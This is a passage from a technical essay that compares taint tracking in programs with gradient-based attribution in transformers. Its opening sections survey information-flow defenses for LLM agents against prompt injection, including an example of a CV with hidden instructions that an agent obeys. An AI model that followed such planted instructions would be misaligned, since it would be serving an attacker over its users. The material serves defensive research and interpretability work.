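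Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each message. One records whether its content is trusted, the other whether it is confidential. Because nobody can follow the labels precisely inside the model, its response gets the combined label of everything in its context:

$$\text{label}(\text{response}) = \text{label}(m_1) \sqcup \text{label}(m_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \text{label}(m_n)$$

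⊔ combines labels in the restrictive direction, so one untrusted message makes the response untrusted, and one confidential message makes it confidential. With two values per label, this is the OR rule again. Costa and colleagues call the rule sound but possibly "overly conservative". Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes is untrusted, and a policy that requires trust for sending messages would block even a harmless reply.

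The FIDES system limits the spread of taint by keeping untrusted data out of the model's context. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which is enough to write the command that sends them. The choice of command and recipient stays trusted, although the message itself is untrusted. If the agent needs to know something about the emails, a separate model without tools can read them and answer in a fixed format. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer, because the untrusted text then has at most one bit of influence on what happens next.

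On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. It completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o than a basic agent under the same enforcement, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. FIDES's formal guarantee covers the data that tools receive but not what someone could infer from which tools the agent calls. Most taint trackers similarly miss information revealed by which branch a program takes. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent system that also adds the label of the conditions under which a step runs, which covers some of this influence but produces more labels.

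Other systems need labels to survive when one agent hands work to another. One agent might fetch a password, another might rewrite it and a third might email it, though no step looks harmful on its own. In *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), labels such as "sensitive read" stay attached until an explicit rule releases the final action. Over four benchmarks, the system reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. It also raised the false positive rate on harmless tasks from 0.8–2.2% to 4.6–7.2%, depending on the benchmark.

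A system can also keep the conservative labels and add a check at the sink. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a language model that receives all the labelled records and the proposed output, and returns either SAFE or BLOCKED. The labels ensure that this checker gets every relevant record, but its decision can still be wrong.

### Generating the response again from fewer documents

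Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, remove labels from the response without relying on such a judgement. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on all the documents in its context and keep the response.
2. For each less restrictive label, select only the documents that this label permits, and measure how likely the original response is with just those documents.
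3. If the response is still nearly as likely, accept the label and look for an even less restrictive one.
4. Run the model again on the selected documents only, and return the new response with the new label.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average probability of the response's tokens. If that average is 0.8 with all documents and 0.75 with only the trusted ones, the perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.33. Siddiqui and colleagues allowed a rise of 0.2 in their agent experiment, so they would drop the untrusted documents in this case. If the average fell to 0.5, the perplexity would rise to 2, and the response would keep its untrusted label.

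Step 4 makes the label safe even when the influence estimate is wrong. The model doesn't receive the excluded documents in the final run, so they can't supply any of the new response's content. They can still affect whether the user gets a trusted response, because the comparison in step 2 uses the response to the full context. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by adding distracting text that keeps the label from improving.

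The tests used two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In a synthetic task, each question came with 14 documents, each with a different label, so there were 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions with either model. Asking the models which documents they had used gave the right labels for only 2% and 13% of questions, respectively.

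On questions about news articles, a less restrictive label was possible in 647 of 3,465 cases. The smaller model found it in 57% of these and the larger one in 39%. Of all the labels each model relaxed, 23% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger were mistakes that left out a document the answer needed. The agent test had only 20 conversations in which the label could improve. The smaller model improved it correctly in 17 of them and the larger one in 19. A mistakenly improved label is still valid, but the new response may be worse because the model no longer has the document it needed.

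With two labels, the method needs one extra evaluation and one extra run. If every document has its own label, the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

### Label creep in simulated agent systems

Developers could also arrange agents so that fewer of them receive sensitive data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using simulations that contain no language model. Each task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and calls marked as sensitive introduce a label. Any agent that receives labelled data keeps the label for the rest of the task and attaches it to everything it sends.

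They measured the loss of utility as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

Most experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% before any label has spread. Gregory and colleagues therefore also compared each arrangement with an ideal network, in which agents that need each other's results have a direct connection and no others do.

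With five agents and four sensitive calls, a star-shaped network lost about 5 percentage points more of its calls than the ideal network. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more and a ring about 3. In a star, all data passes through a central agent, which soon picks up the label and spreads it to the others. A mesh, where every agent connects directly to every other, did as well as the ideal network. Across nine arrangements, the loss had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the share of possible connections present in the network.

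Spreading the task over more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent then handled less of the data. But a mesh has 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and each connection has to be monitored. Assigning the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents helped in every arrangement.

Even the ideal network lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss and that agents need safe ways to remove labels. This conclusion partly follows from their assumptions, since labels in the simulation never disappear. The loss is also only a proxy, because a real policy would block some labelled calls and allow others.

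### Labels and gradients on the same model

Removing labels safely requires some estimate of influence inside the model, and gradients are one candidate. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, use them to measure influence in bits. They imagine adding a little random noise to a passage's token vectors and ask how much the model's next token would reveal about the noise. For small amounts of noise, they proved that the answer is at most approximately

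$$\tfrac12 \log\det(I + \tau M)$$

where τ is the variance of the noise and *M* combines the gradients of the next-token probabilities with respect to the passage. In one example, an applicant's CV contains hidden instructions to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The hidden instructions have a score of 82 bits, the system prompt with the real hiring criteria 27, and the neutral text 16. A taint tracker would give all three labels to the recommendation.

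Xu and colleagues come closest to directly comparing taint labels with gradients in transformers. Their sources are the placeholders that a program fills in before it sends a prompt to a model, and their sink is the model's whole response. They didn't test attribution patching or components inside the model, such as attention heads and neurons.

The evaluation used 4,918 pairs of placeholder and response for each of four models, with prompts from public code. Three other language models judged whether each response visibly used the placeholder, which is a looser standard than changing the text and measuring the effect. Between 12% and 14% of placeholders had no visible influence. The OR rule marks every placeholder as influential, so its recall is 100% and its precision is about 87%. That precision is far higher than the 40% in the five-token example, presumably because programmers mostly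 put text in a prompt because they want the model to use it.

Xu and colleagues then set each method's cut-off to miss about 1% of the real influences and counted how many of the OR rule's false labels the method removed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The middle column is the average of the F1 scores for finding the placeholders that matter and the ones that don't, calculated with a separate cut-off.

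| Method | Average F1 | False labels removed at 1% missed |
|---|---|---|
| OR rule | about 47% | 0% |
| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 59.6% | 0.6% |
| Removing the placeholder's text | 77.5% | 14.1% |
| Replacing the placeholder's text | 80.2% | 22.2% |
| Sightline, from attention weights | 86.0% | 65.6% |

The gradient method removed almost nothing because of saturation, this time in the final softmax. If the model gives its chosen token a probability *p*, the gradient of the log-probability is at most

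$$\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,\lVert J\rVert$$

where *J* contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the placeholder. As *p* approaches 1, the gradient disappears, even if the placeholder decided the answer. GIF's score has the same factor of 1 − *p*. For a fifth of Qwen3-8B's responses, the model left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. A cut-off that keeps nearly all of these influences has to be so low that it keeps nearly all of the false labels too.

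Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall for their method on agent security benchmarks. They test whether injected or private text ranks among the most influential tokens, which doesn't require a single cut-off for all prompts. Xu and colleagues also reimplemented the method for their comparison, so part of the difference may come from the implementation.

Sightline measures each head's attention to a placeholder and learns from labelled examples which heads' attention indicates real use. For some heads, more attention is treated as evidence that the placeholder was not used. When Xu and colleagues prevented the method from treating attention this way, it ranked placeholders less accurately, which is further evidence against using a simple cut-off on attention.

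They also tested it on a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, this time allowing the method to miss 5% of real influences. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, while the best of the seven other methods removed 38% and the rest at most 16%. Under a policy that blocks consequential tool calls with an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls got through.

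## Repairing the propagation rule of a single operation

Sightline removes false labels by evaluating a whole response after the model produces it. Another approach is to correct the propagation rule of each operation so that fewer errors arise. Researchers have tried this in both fields, using more exact label rules for programs and substitutes for the derivative in transformers.

### From special cases to single bits

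The simplest repair is a list of exceptions that clear the label on results like a XOR a, which is always zero. Such an exception typically applies when both operands of an instruction are the same register. If a program copies a to b and then computes a XOR b, the result is still zero, but the false label stays because the operands are in different registers.

Tracking taint in smaller units can help in other cases. Yadegari and Debray's *Bit-Level Taint Analysis* gives an example from obfuscated code, which is code scrambled to hide what it does. The program has a tainted input a and a constant b. It stores half the bits of each in one byte and the rest in another, and later reassembles b. With one label per byte, both mixed bytes are tainted, so the reassembled b is tainted too, even though it is still the same constant.

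To fix this, the rule for AND has to use the bits' values as well as a label for each bit. The program separates the bits with a mask, an AND with a constant that has a 1 for every bit to keep and a 0 for every bit to drop. Under the OR rule, a tainted bit combined with a clean 0 stays tainted, so the dropped bits of `a` still taint `b`.

### The AND rule as a truth table

If a and b are single bits, a AND b is 0 whenever b is 0, whatever a is, so a label on a should not pass to the result. If b is 1, the result equals a, so the label should pass. The table gives the correct label of the result in every case. The plain OR rule would put T in all twelve label cells.

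| a | b | a AND b | Only a tainted | Only b tainted | Both tainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | F | F | T |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | T | F | T |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | F | T | T |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | T | T | T |

As a formula, the rule is

$$t_{\text{out}} = (t_a \land b) \lor (t_b \land a) \lor (t_a \land t_b)$$

The last term is needed in the top row, where both bits are 0. Changing either bit alone leaves the result at 0, but changing both makes it 1, so an attacker who controls both bits controls the result.

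*Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues, 2009) applies this kind of rule to the logic gates of a processor. Because the processor also uses gates to carry out branches, the design tracks influence through branches, which most software trackers miss.

### Rules learned from observed behaviour

Writing such rules by hand for a real processor is slow and error-prone. The x86 manuals are thousands of pages long, and similar instructions can differ in odd ways. For example, on 64-bit x86 processors, a 32-bit AND sets the upper half of the 64-bit register to zero, while a 16-bit AND leaves the upper bits unchanged.

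Chua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *One Engine To Serve ’em All*, infer the rules by experiment instead. Their tool, TaintInduce, treats an instruction as a black box:

1. Take the current contents of the registers and memory that the instruction uses, and add some random alternatives.
2. Execute the instruction on each of these starting states. Then flip one input bit at a time, execute it again, and record which output bits change.
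3. For each pair of an input bit and an output bit, find a short logical condition that describes the states in which the flip had an effect.
4. During tracking, pass the label from the input bit to the output bit only when that condition holds.

For AND, flipping a changes the result only when b is 1, and flipping b changes it only when a is 1. The tool can therefore find the first two terms of the formula by itself. Single flips can't reveal the last term, because neither flip changes the result in the top row of the table.

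Testing every value of a 64-bit register would take about 18 quintillion runs, so the tool tests only a sample. For an AND that keeps only the lowest byte of a register, 100 random starting states covered 251 of that byte's 256 possible values. In its exact mode, the tool applies a rule only in states it has tested. The default mode extends rules to untested states, which is faster but can over-taint.

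Chua and colleagues compared their tool, TaintInduce, with three established trackers, TEMU, libdft and Triton, on millions of instructions that handled tainted data. The tools agreed on 93.27% of them. The older trackers over-tainted on about 6.64%, and TaintInduce did so on 0.09%. The 6.64% figure may be slightly too high, because a test that flips one bit at a time wrongly counts a label as false if the output changes only when several bits flip together.

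Some of the errors were basic. The AND rules in libdft and Triton kept one operand's label even when the other operand was an unlabelled zero. libdft also had no labels for the processor's flags, which are single bits that record facts such as whether a result was zero. Later branches read these flags. The experiments also exposed an error in Intel's manual and 17 missing or wrongly implemented instructions in Unicorn, the processor emulator the tool runs on.

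TaintInduce's own rules are less reliable than the 0.09% suggests. When Chua and colleagues checked 1,530 instructions individually in the default mode, they could confirm that only about 70% were free of over-tainting. Presumably the faulty rules mostly concern instructions or values that are rare in ordinary programs.

### What a derivative already includes

In a transformer, the closest relative of AND is the product of two numbers. If a changes by δa and b by δb, the product changes by

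$$(a+\delta_a)(b+\delta_b) - ab = b\,\delta_a + a\,\delta_b + \delta_a\delta_b$$

The three terms match those of the AND rule. The derivative supplies the first two, so attribution already scales the influence of a by b, without the special rule that taint trackers needed. But the derivative leaves out the last term, the effect of changing both operands together.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how large an error this omission can cause. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, both of which depend on the residual stream. If the stream is the single number 3, and the model multiplies it by 4 to get the query and by 5 to get the key, the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Replacing the stream with 0 lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it counts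 the full loss twice, once through the query and once through the key.

Their method, GIM, halves the derivative at such products, which gives the correct 180. However, the correction assumes that both factors depend equally on whatever the researcher patches. Patching a head that affects only the query would also lower the score by 180 if it reduced the query from 12 to 0. The ordinary gradient correctly gives 180 in this case, but halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for single components. The right rule, like the XOR exception, depends on where the operands came from, which can't be determined from the operation alone.

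### Two sets of substitute rules

Two recent methods, GIM and *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keep attribution patching's formula and its three passes but change the derivatives of particular operations. *RelP* takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer and is designed to keep the total score constant across layers. The table shows what each method does in the main experiments.

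| Operation | GIM | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax in attention | derivative at flatter attention weights | ordinary derivative |
| Normalisation | treat the standard deviation as a constant | treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| Query times key, and attention weight times value | half the derivative | ordinary derivative |
| Products inside gated MLPs | half the derivative | half the derivative |
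| Activation function | ordinary derivative | output divided by input |

RelP's rule for activation functions replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of a straight line from zero to the current point. This predicts the effect of patching exactly only when patching sets the input to zero. For example, GELU, a common activation function, has a value of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08 at an input of 1. If patching lowers the input to 0, the output falls by 0.84, as RelP predicts, while the ordinary derivative predicts a fall of 1.08. If patching raises the input to 2 instead, the output rises by 1.11, and the ordinary derivative's prediction of 1.08 is much closer than RelP's 0.84.

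Even so, RelP worked well in practice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 indirect object prompts in eight models. RelP's estimates had a higher correlation with the true effects in 23 of 24 comparisons. The table shows some of the correlations, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
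|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The biggest gains are for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching was known to be poor. Estimates for attention outputs mostly had little room to improve. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP's estimates were better but still not good. Correlation also doesn't measure errors in scale, so estimates that were all double the correct values would still have a correlation of 1.

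RelP also did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps at finding circuits for subject–verb agreement in a small model, with much less compute. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test their rules separately, so it's unclear which helped. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalisation from GPT-2 didn't make attribution patching more accurate, which gives some reason to suspect that the activation rule matters more.

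### Softmax and the firing squad

GIM's change to softmax deals with redundancy. Suppose two tokens have large attention weights and the same value vector. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other token, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. The prisoner still dies if either soldier holds back, so testing them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither caused the death.

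The formula for the gradient shows why it vanishes here. If s_k is the weight on token *k* and g_k is the metric's derivative with respect to that weight, then the derivative with respect to token *j*'s score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{score}_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all the tokens with large weights contribute equally, their differences in the brackets are zero, which leaves only the tokens with tiny weights in the sum. GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before calculating the weights for the backward pass. This moves some weight to the remaining tokens, so their differences have more effect on the sum.

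For example, suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output. The table shows how the output changes when we lower one or both of the large scores to 0.

| | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.003 | −0.33 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.008 | −0.017 |
| GIM's softmax rule | −0.095 | −0.19 |

GIM estimates the joint effect of changing the scores together much more accurately than the ordinary gradient does. For the effect of changing a single score, GIM's estimate is nearly 30 times too large, and the ordinary gradient is far better. Activation patching measures the single-score effect when it replaces one score at a time, which is not the effect GIM is meant to estimate. The exact AND rule covers both effects because it marks a result that either kind of change could alter, but a numerical attribution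 can give the size of only one of them.

Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input, depending on the model and dataset.

The evaluation on the MIB benchmark used GIM's backward pass to score edges and measured the average faithfulness of the resulting circuits over a range of sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. It scored highest in ten of the combinations, and patching every edge separately scored slightly higher in the other.

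A score above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, because they leave out edges that work against the right answer. The benchmark's other measure rewards circuits for matching the full model, and GIM did about as well as EAP-IG on it. Edin and colleagues object that this measure penalises a method for correctly finding edges with a negative effect. GIM's advantage may therefore be mainly that it distinguishes helpful edges from harmful ones.

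The softmax rule also seems to contribute the least. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and scored the tokens of yes-or-no questions in five models. They then replaced the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the model's output fell, as a share of its original value. The average fall was 0.66 both with the full method and without the softmax rule, 0.47 without the normalisation rule, and 0.31 without the halving. On a second measure, the softmax rule helped a little.

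### When one signal splits and rejoins

As with the ARM instruction BIC, a sequence of exact rules can give an inexact result. Another example is a multiplexer, a small circuit that uses a bit s to choose between two other bits:

$$\text{out} = (s \land a) \lor (\lnot s \land b)$$

Suppose s is tainted, and a and b are both untainted 1s. The output is 1 whichever of them s selects, so it should be untainted. But each AND has an untainted 1 as its other operand, so it correctly passes on the taint from s. The OR then receives two tainted bits and taints the output, because the labels don't record that one bit is always the opposite of the other.

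The same loss can happen without any cancellation. Yan and Yin multiply a single tainted bit by 3 and then by 3 again. The first product is 0 or 3 (binary 00 or 11), so both of its bits are correctly tainted. The labels don't record that the two bits are always equal, so the rule for the second multiplication must also allow for inputs of 1 and 2, and it taints all four bits of the result. Multiplying by 9 in one step gives 0000 or 1001, so an exact rule taints only the two outer bits.

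Combining exact rules can only over-taint, since rules that never miss a dependence separately don't miss one together either.

Richer labels can recover some of the lost information. Yadegari and Debray give each bit a label that names its source, and give its negation a different label. When the program computes a AND (NOT a), the labels show that the operands are opposites, so the result is clean. In longer calculations, though, a label would have to describe how every earlier operation combined the source bits, and would end up duplicating the calculation. Their tool keeps such labels only for the processor's flags.

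A tracker could also treat several gates as one block and use an exact rule for the block. This works for the multiplexer, but the truth table doubles in size with each added input bit, and at 32 bits it has over four billion rows.

*On the Complexity of Generating Gate Level Information Flow Tracking Logic* (Hu, Oberg and colleagues, 2012) studies how difficult it is to generate tracking logic for a circuit. A short argument shows that exact labels are hard to compute in general. Take any logical formula, AND its result with one extra input, and taint every input. If some input values make the formula true, then changing the extra input with those values changes the output, so the exact label is T. If no values do, the output is always 0 and the exact label is F. A tracker with exact labels would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any input values make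 a formula true. This problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

### Exact rules for a finite change

Derivatives handle the multiplexer correctly. If we write it as sa + (1 − s)b, the derivative with respect to s is a − b, which is zero when a and b are equal. The chain rule always combines exact local derivatives into the exact derivative of the whole calculation, but that derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change.

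A rule for finite changes can also be exact. If patching lowers one value by 2 and this lowers the next value by 6, the right coefficient for that operation is 3, and such ratios multiply correctly along a chain. Ryan and colleagues' proximal gradients follow this idea for ordinary programs. But the ratio depends on how far each value moves, which depends on everything before it. In a transformer, the only sure way to measure these changes is activation patching, which runs the later layers again with the patch in place.

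A substitute rule therefore depends on an assumption about how far the values move. RelP's activation rule is exact when the values move to zero, and GIM's softmax rule relies on similar scores moving together. Edin and colleagues write that this second assumption can fail, and that it is difficult to check for a patch in an early layer because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

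Zhang and Wang found little relation between a neuron's local curvature and the curvature of the whole network. They give no error bound for the full network, because the curvature of different layers interacts and the resulting factors can multiply with depth.

They also tested GIM on single heads. The table shows the top-5 relative error, in percent, for attribution patching first and GIM second.

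| Model | Indirect object | Later year | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 / 54.7 | 44.1 / 41.4 | not tested |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 / 34.1 | 35.7 / 39.7 | 68.7 / 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 / 24.8 | not tested | 41.6 / 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 / 25.7 | not tested | 51.7 / 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 / 30.6 | 19.5 / 21.2 | 53.2 / 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | not tested | 60.8 / 89.5 |

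GIM was worse than attribution patching in 12 of the 13 tests. It was also worse at finding the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the true top five heads and GIM found 24%.

Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, not to estimate each head's effect. The three-token example suggests why these goals conflict. A rule that counts the combined effect of redundant tokens will overstate the effect of changing one of them. This is probably only part of the explanation, since patching one early head can change several later scores at once.

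Two details weaken the case against GIM. Zhang and Wang describe only the softmax change in their version of GIM, so their test may have left out the normalisation and halving rules that helped most in Edin and colleagues' own experiments. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The harm seems concentrated in the few heads with the largest effects, the ones researchers usually want to find.

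Testing a rule against what the operation really does, and correcting it where it is known to fail, is the part of taint repair that carries over best to attribution. RelP's results suggest that this can greatly improve attribution for MLP outputs with almost no extra computation. But a substitute rule that suits changing several inputs together may be wrong for changing just one, so researchers have to decide which effect they want to measure before they choose the rule. Even then, neither a good local rule nor a conserved total guarantees that each component gets the right share of the attribution.

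## Checking influence by changing a value and running again

Even exact rules can over-taint when a tracker combines them, and substitute derivatives suit some changes better than others. An analyst can avoid propagation rules by changing the source, running the program again and marking whatever comes out different. Ryan and colleagues used this experiment as a reference for scoring other methods. It can also replace taint tracking, although it makes mistakes too.

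### Taint inference by mutation

Mathis, Avdiienko and colleagues, in *Detecting Information Flow by Mutating Input Data* (2017), describe Mutaflow, a tool that looks for leaks of private data in Android apps. A source is a call that returns something private, such as the user's phone number. A sink is a call that can send data out, such as one that sends a text message. The tool works in four steps:

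1. Run the app at least twice without changes and record what reaches each sink. Ignore any sink whose value varies between these runs.
2. Change the value that one source returns, by replacing the middle character of a text or by substituting a random number.
3. Replay the same clicks and other inputs.
4. Report a flow to every sink that now receives a different value.

Mutaflow can detect influence however the data travels. In one example, the phone number passes through machine code that analysis tools for Java can't follow. A tracker would need a rule for that code, but Mutaflow only has to observe that the text message has changed. It also detects influence through branches, such as when an app disguises a device number by testing each digit and writing a different letter for each. It correctly reports nothing when the app multiplies a private number by zero.

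Mathis and colleagues compared Mutaflow with FlowDroid, a taint tool that analyses an app's code without running it. The table lists precision first, then recall.

| Apps | FlowDroid | Mutaflow |
|---|---|---|
| 111 small test apps | 86% / 58% | 98% / 68% |
| 20 real health and fitness apps | 58% / 20% | 94% / 82% |

FlowDroid finished analyzing only 11 of the 20 real apps, which explains much of its low recall there. The recall figures for these apps also leave out any flow that both tools missed. Mutaflow's remaining errors on the small apps came from randomness, such as a time stamp in a message, which makes the message look as if the source had changed it. Mutaflow also misses flows that the recorded clicks never trigger. The two tools found partly different flows, and together they found 90% of the flows in the small apps.

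On the 11 real apps that FlowDroid completed, Mutaflow took over an hour per app on one phone, while FlowDroid took about three and a half minutes on a large server.

*GREYONE* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with DataFlowSanitizer, which tracks taint at run time. Its fuzzer alters an input file one byte at a time and records the variables that decide each branch. On 15 programs, counting only branches the fuzzer had not yet taken, the fuzzer reported on average 1.3 times more branches that depend on the input than DataFlowSanitizer did. On one program, DataFlowSanitizer found only a quarter of the dependences the fuzzer found. Most of those it missed involved influence through earlier branches.

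Gan and colleagues could not establish the true dependences, so neither tool's recall is known. When only DataFlowSanitizer reported a branch, the label could be false or the fuzzer could have missed a real dependence. The fuzzer changes one byte at a time so that it's clear which byte caused a difference, but it can miss effects that require two bytes to change together.

Recording and comparing the variables added less than 25% to the time needed to run the altered files.

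### The same experiment inside a transformer

Activation patching, which replaces one component's activation and measures the change in the metric, follows the same steps as Mutaflow:

| Step | Mutaflow | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Record a normal run | the values that reach the sinks | the metric on the clean prompt |
| Change one value partway through | what a call returns | one component's activation |
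| Choose the replacement | another character or a random number | the activation from the contrast prompt |
| Continue the run | the rest of the app | the later layers |
| Compare | report any difference | subtract one metric from the other |

Neither method needs a rule for the operations between the changed value and the output, so saturation and linearization error don't arise. A transformer also gives essentially the same result each time it runs on the same prompt, which removes the false positives that randomness caused in Android apps. But almost every component has at least a small effect. Reporting every difference would flag nearly all of them, so researchers have to look at the size of the change.

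The replacement value can make the result misleading in both settings. The app may reject a random number as invalid, and the sink then changes only because the app has run its error handling. The model does produce the activation taken from the contrast prompt, but it may never produce it together with the rest of the clean run's activations.

### Screening and verification

Because exact patching takes one run per component, Kramár and colleagues screen with attribution patching and then verify from the top of the list down. This can miss important components, because attribution patching ranks some of them far too low, such as head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small. Someone who verifies only the top 20 heads misses L4H11 and gets no sign that a head is missing, because all 20 measurements are correct.

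GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher can patch them all. In a model with billions of neurons, researchers can verify only a tiny share of them by patching.

Screening can also work without gradients. Kramár and colleagues patched fixed blocks of components together and then tested the members of the blocks with the largest effects. This can reveal a component that the gradient misses because of saturation, but a block whose two main members have effects of +2 and −2 looks unimportant because those effects cancel. They recommend this method for a single prompt pair when the components are as large as whole layers, where gradients are less reliable and there are still too many candidates to patch one by one.

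### Bounding the effects that screening missed

A statistical test can limit how large a missed effect is likely to be. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components instead of single ones:

1. Include each component in the subset with a small probability *p*.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs without it from the average change in the runs with it.

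In symbols, the estimate for component *n* is

$$\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n) = \text{mean}\big[I(\text{subset}) \mid n \text{ included}\big] - \text{mean}\big[I(\text{subset}) \mid n \text{ left out}\big]$$

Every run provides information about every component, so the number of runs doesn't have to match the number of components. The estimates are noisy, but their spread measures the noise. Suppose the two averages for an unverified neuron differ by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.02. At 99% confidence, its true effect is below about 0.05 + 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.097. The largest such bound among all unverified components is the bound for the whole group.

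Kramár and colleagues tested this on the components outside the top 1,024. One case had a large false negative, and the bound settled near its true size fairly early. Another had none, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. The test takes relatively little compute for large sets of prompts, because each run can use a different prompt pair.

The calculation assumes that patching a set of components changes the metric by the sum of their separate effects. If components interact, the estimates are biased. In a simple model of interactions, the bias is proportional to *p*, so patching smaller subsets reduces it. But at a *p* of 1%, a thousand runs patch each component only about ten times.

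The bound can fail badly. Suppose a model needs all of 50 components to answer correctly, and patching one or more of them lowers the metric by 2. With *p* at 5%, a run that doesn't patch a particular component still patches at least one of the other 49 about 92% of the time. The average change is −2 when that component is patched and about −1.84 when it isn't, so the test estimates its effect as −0.16 instead of −2. More runs would narrow the uncertainty around −0.16 without correcting the error.

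### Correcting many estimates with a few exact ones

Checking an estimate with an exact measurement normally improves only that estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang et al., October 2026) proposes using these measurements to correct the unchecked estimates too. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on two patterns in the errors. Many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and each component's error tends to recur across many prompts of the same task.

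For a single prompt, Guided-AP first takes exact measurements of a small sample of components, spaced evenly through the attribution ranking. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component, and uses the rest of its budget to verify the components with the largest estimates. If the errors in a sample of five are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.40, the median is −0.02. The mean is +0.064, which has the wrong sign for most components. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested.

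They used 256 exact measurements per layer on neurons in three models. The table shows how much lower the average error was than it would have been if they had used the same running time only for verification.

| Model | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

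The separate sample is essential because the components with the largest estimates evidently have different errors from the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components they had chosen to verify because of their large estimates, the average error rose in eight of the nine cases and nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

Guided-AP does little about hidden false negatives. It adds the same number to all unmeasured estimates, so a badly underestimated neuron keeps its rank among them. Both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects, but Guided-AP estimated thousands of smaller effects more accurately.

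To estimate average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects of some attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on calibration prompts and calculated the average error of each head's estimate. They then added this error to the head's average estimate on new prompts, where they made no exact measurements. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, even though they had measured only 13% to 18% of the heads.

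The correction raised the error by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it had no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. A likely cause is that the calibration measures a head mainly on prompts where its estimate is large, and its error on those prompts may not be typical. By their projections, in the cases where the calibration helps, it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it uses. Zhang and Wang's reliability score needs no calibration, but it only identifies estimates that may be wrong.

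### When either of two components is enough

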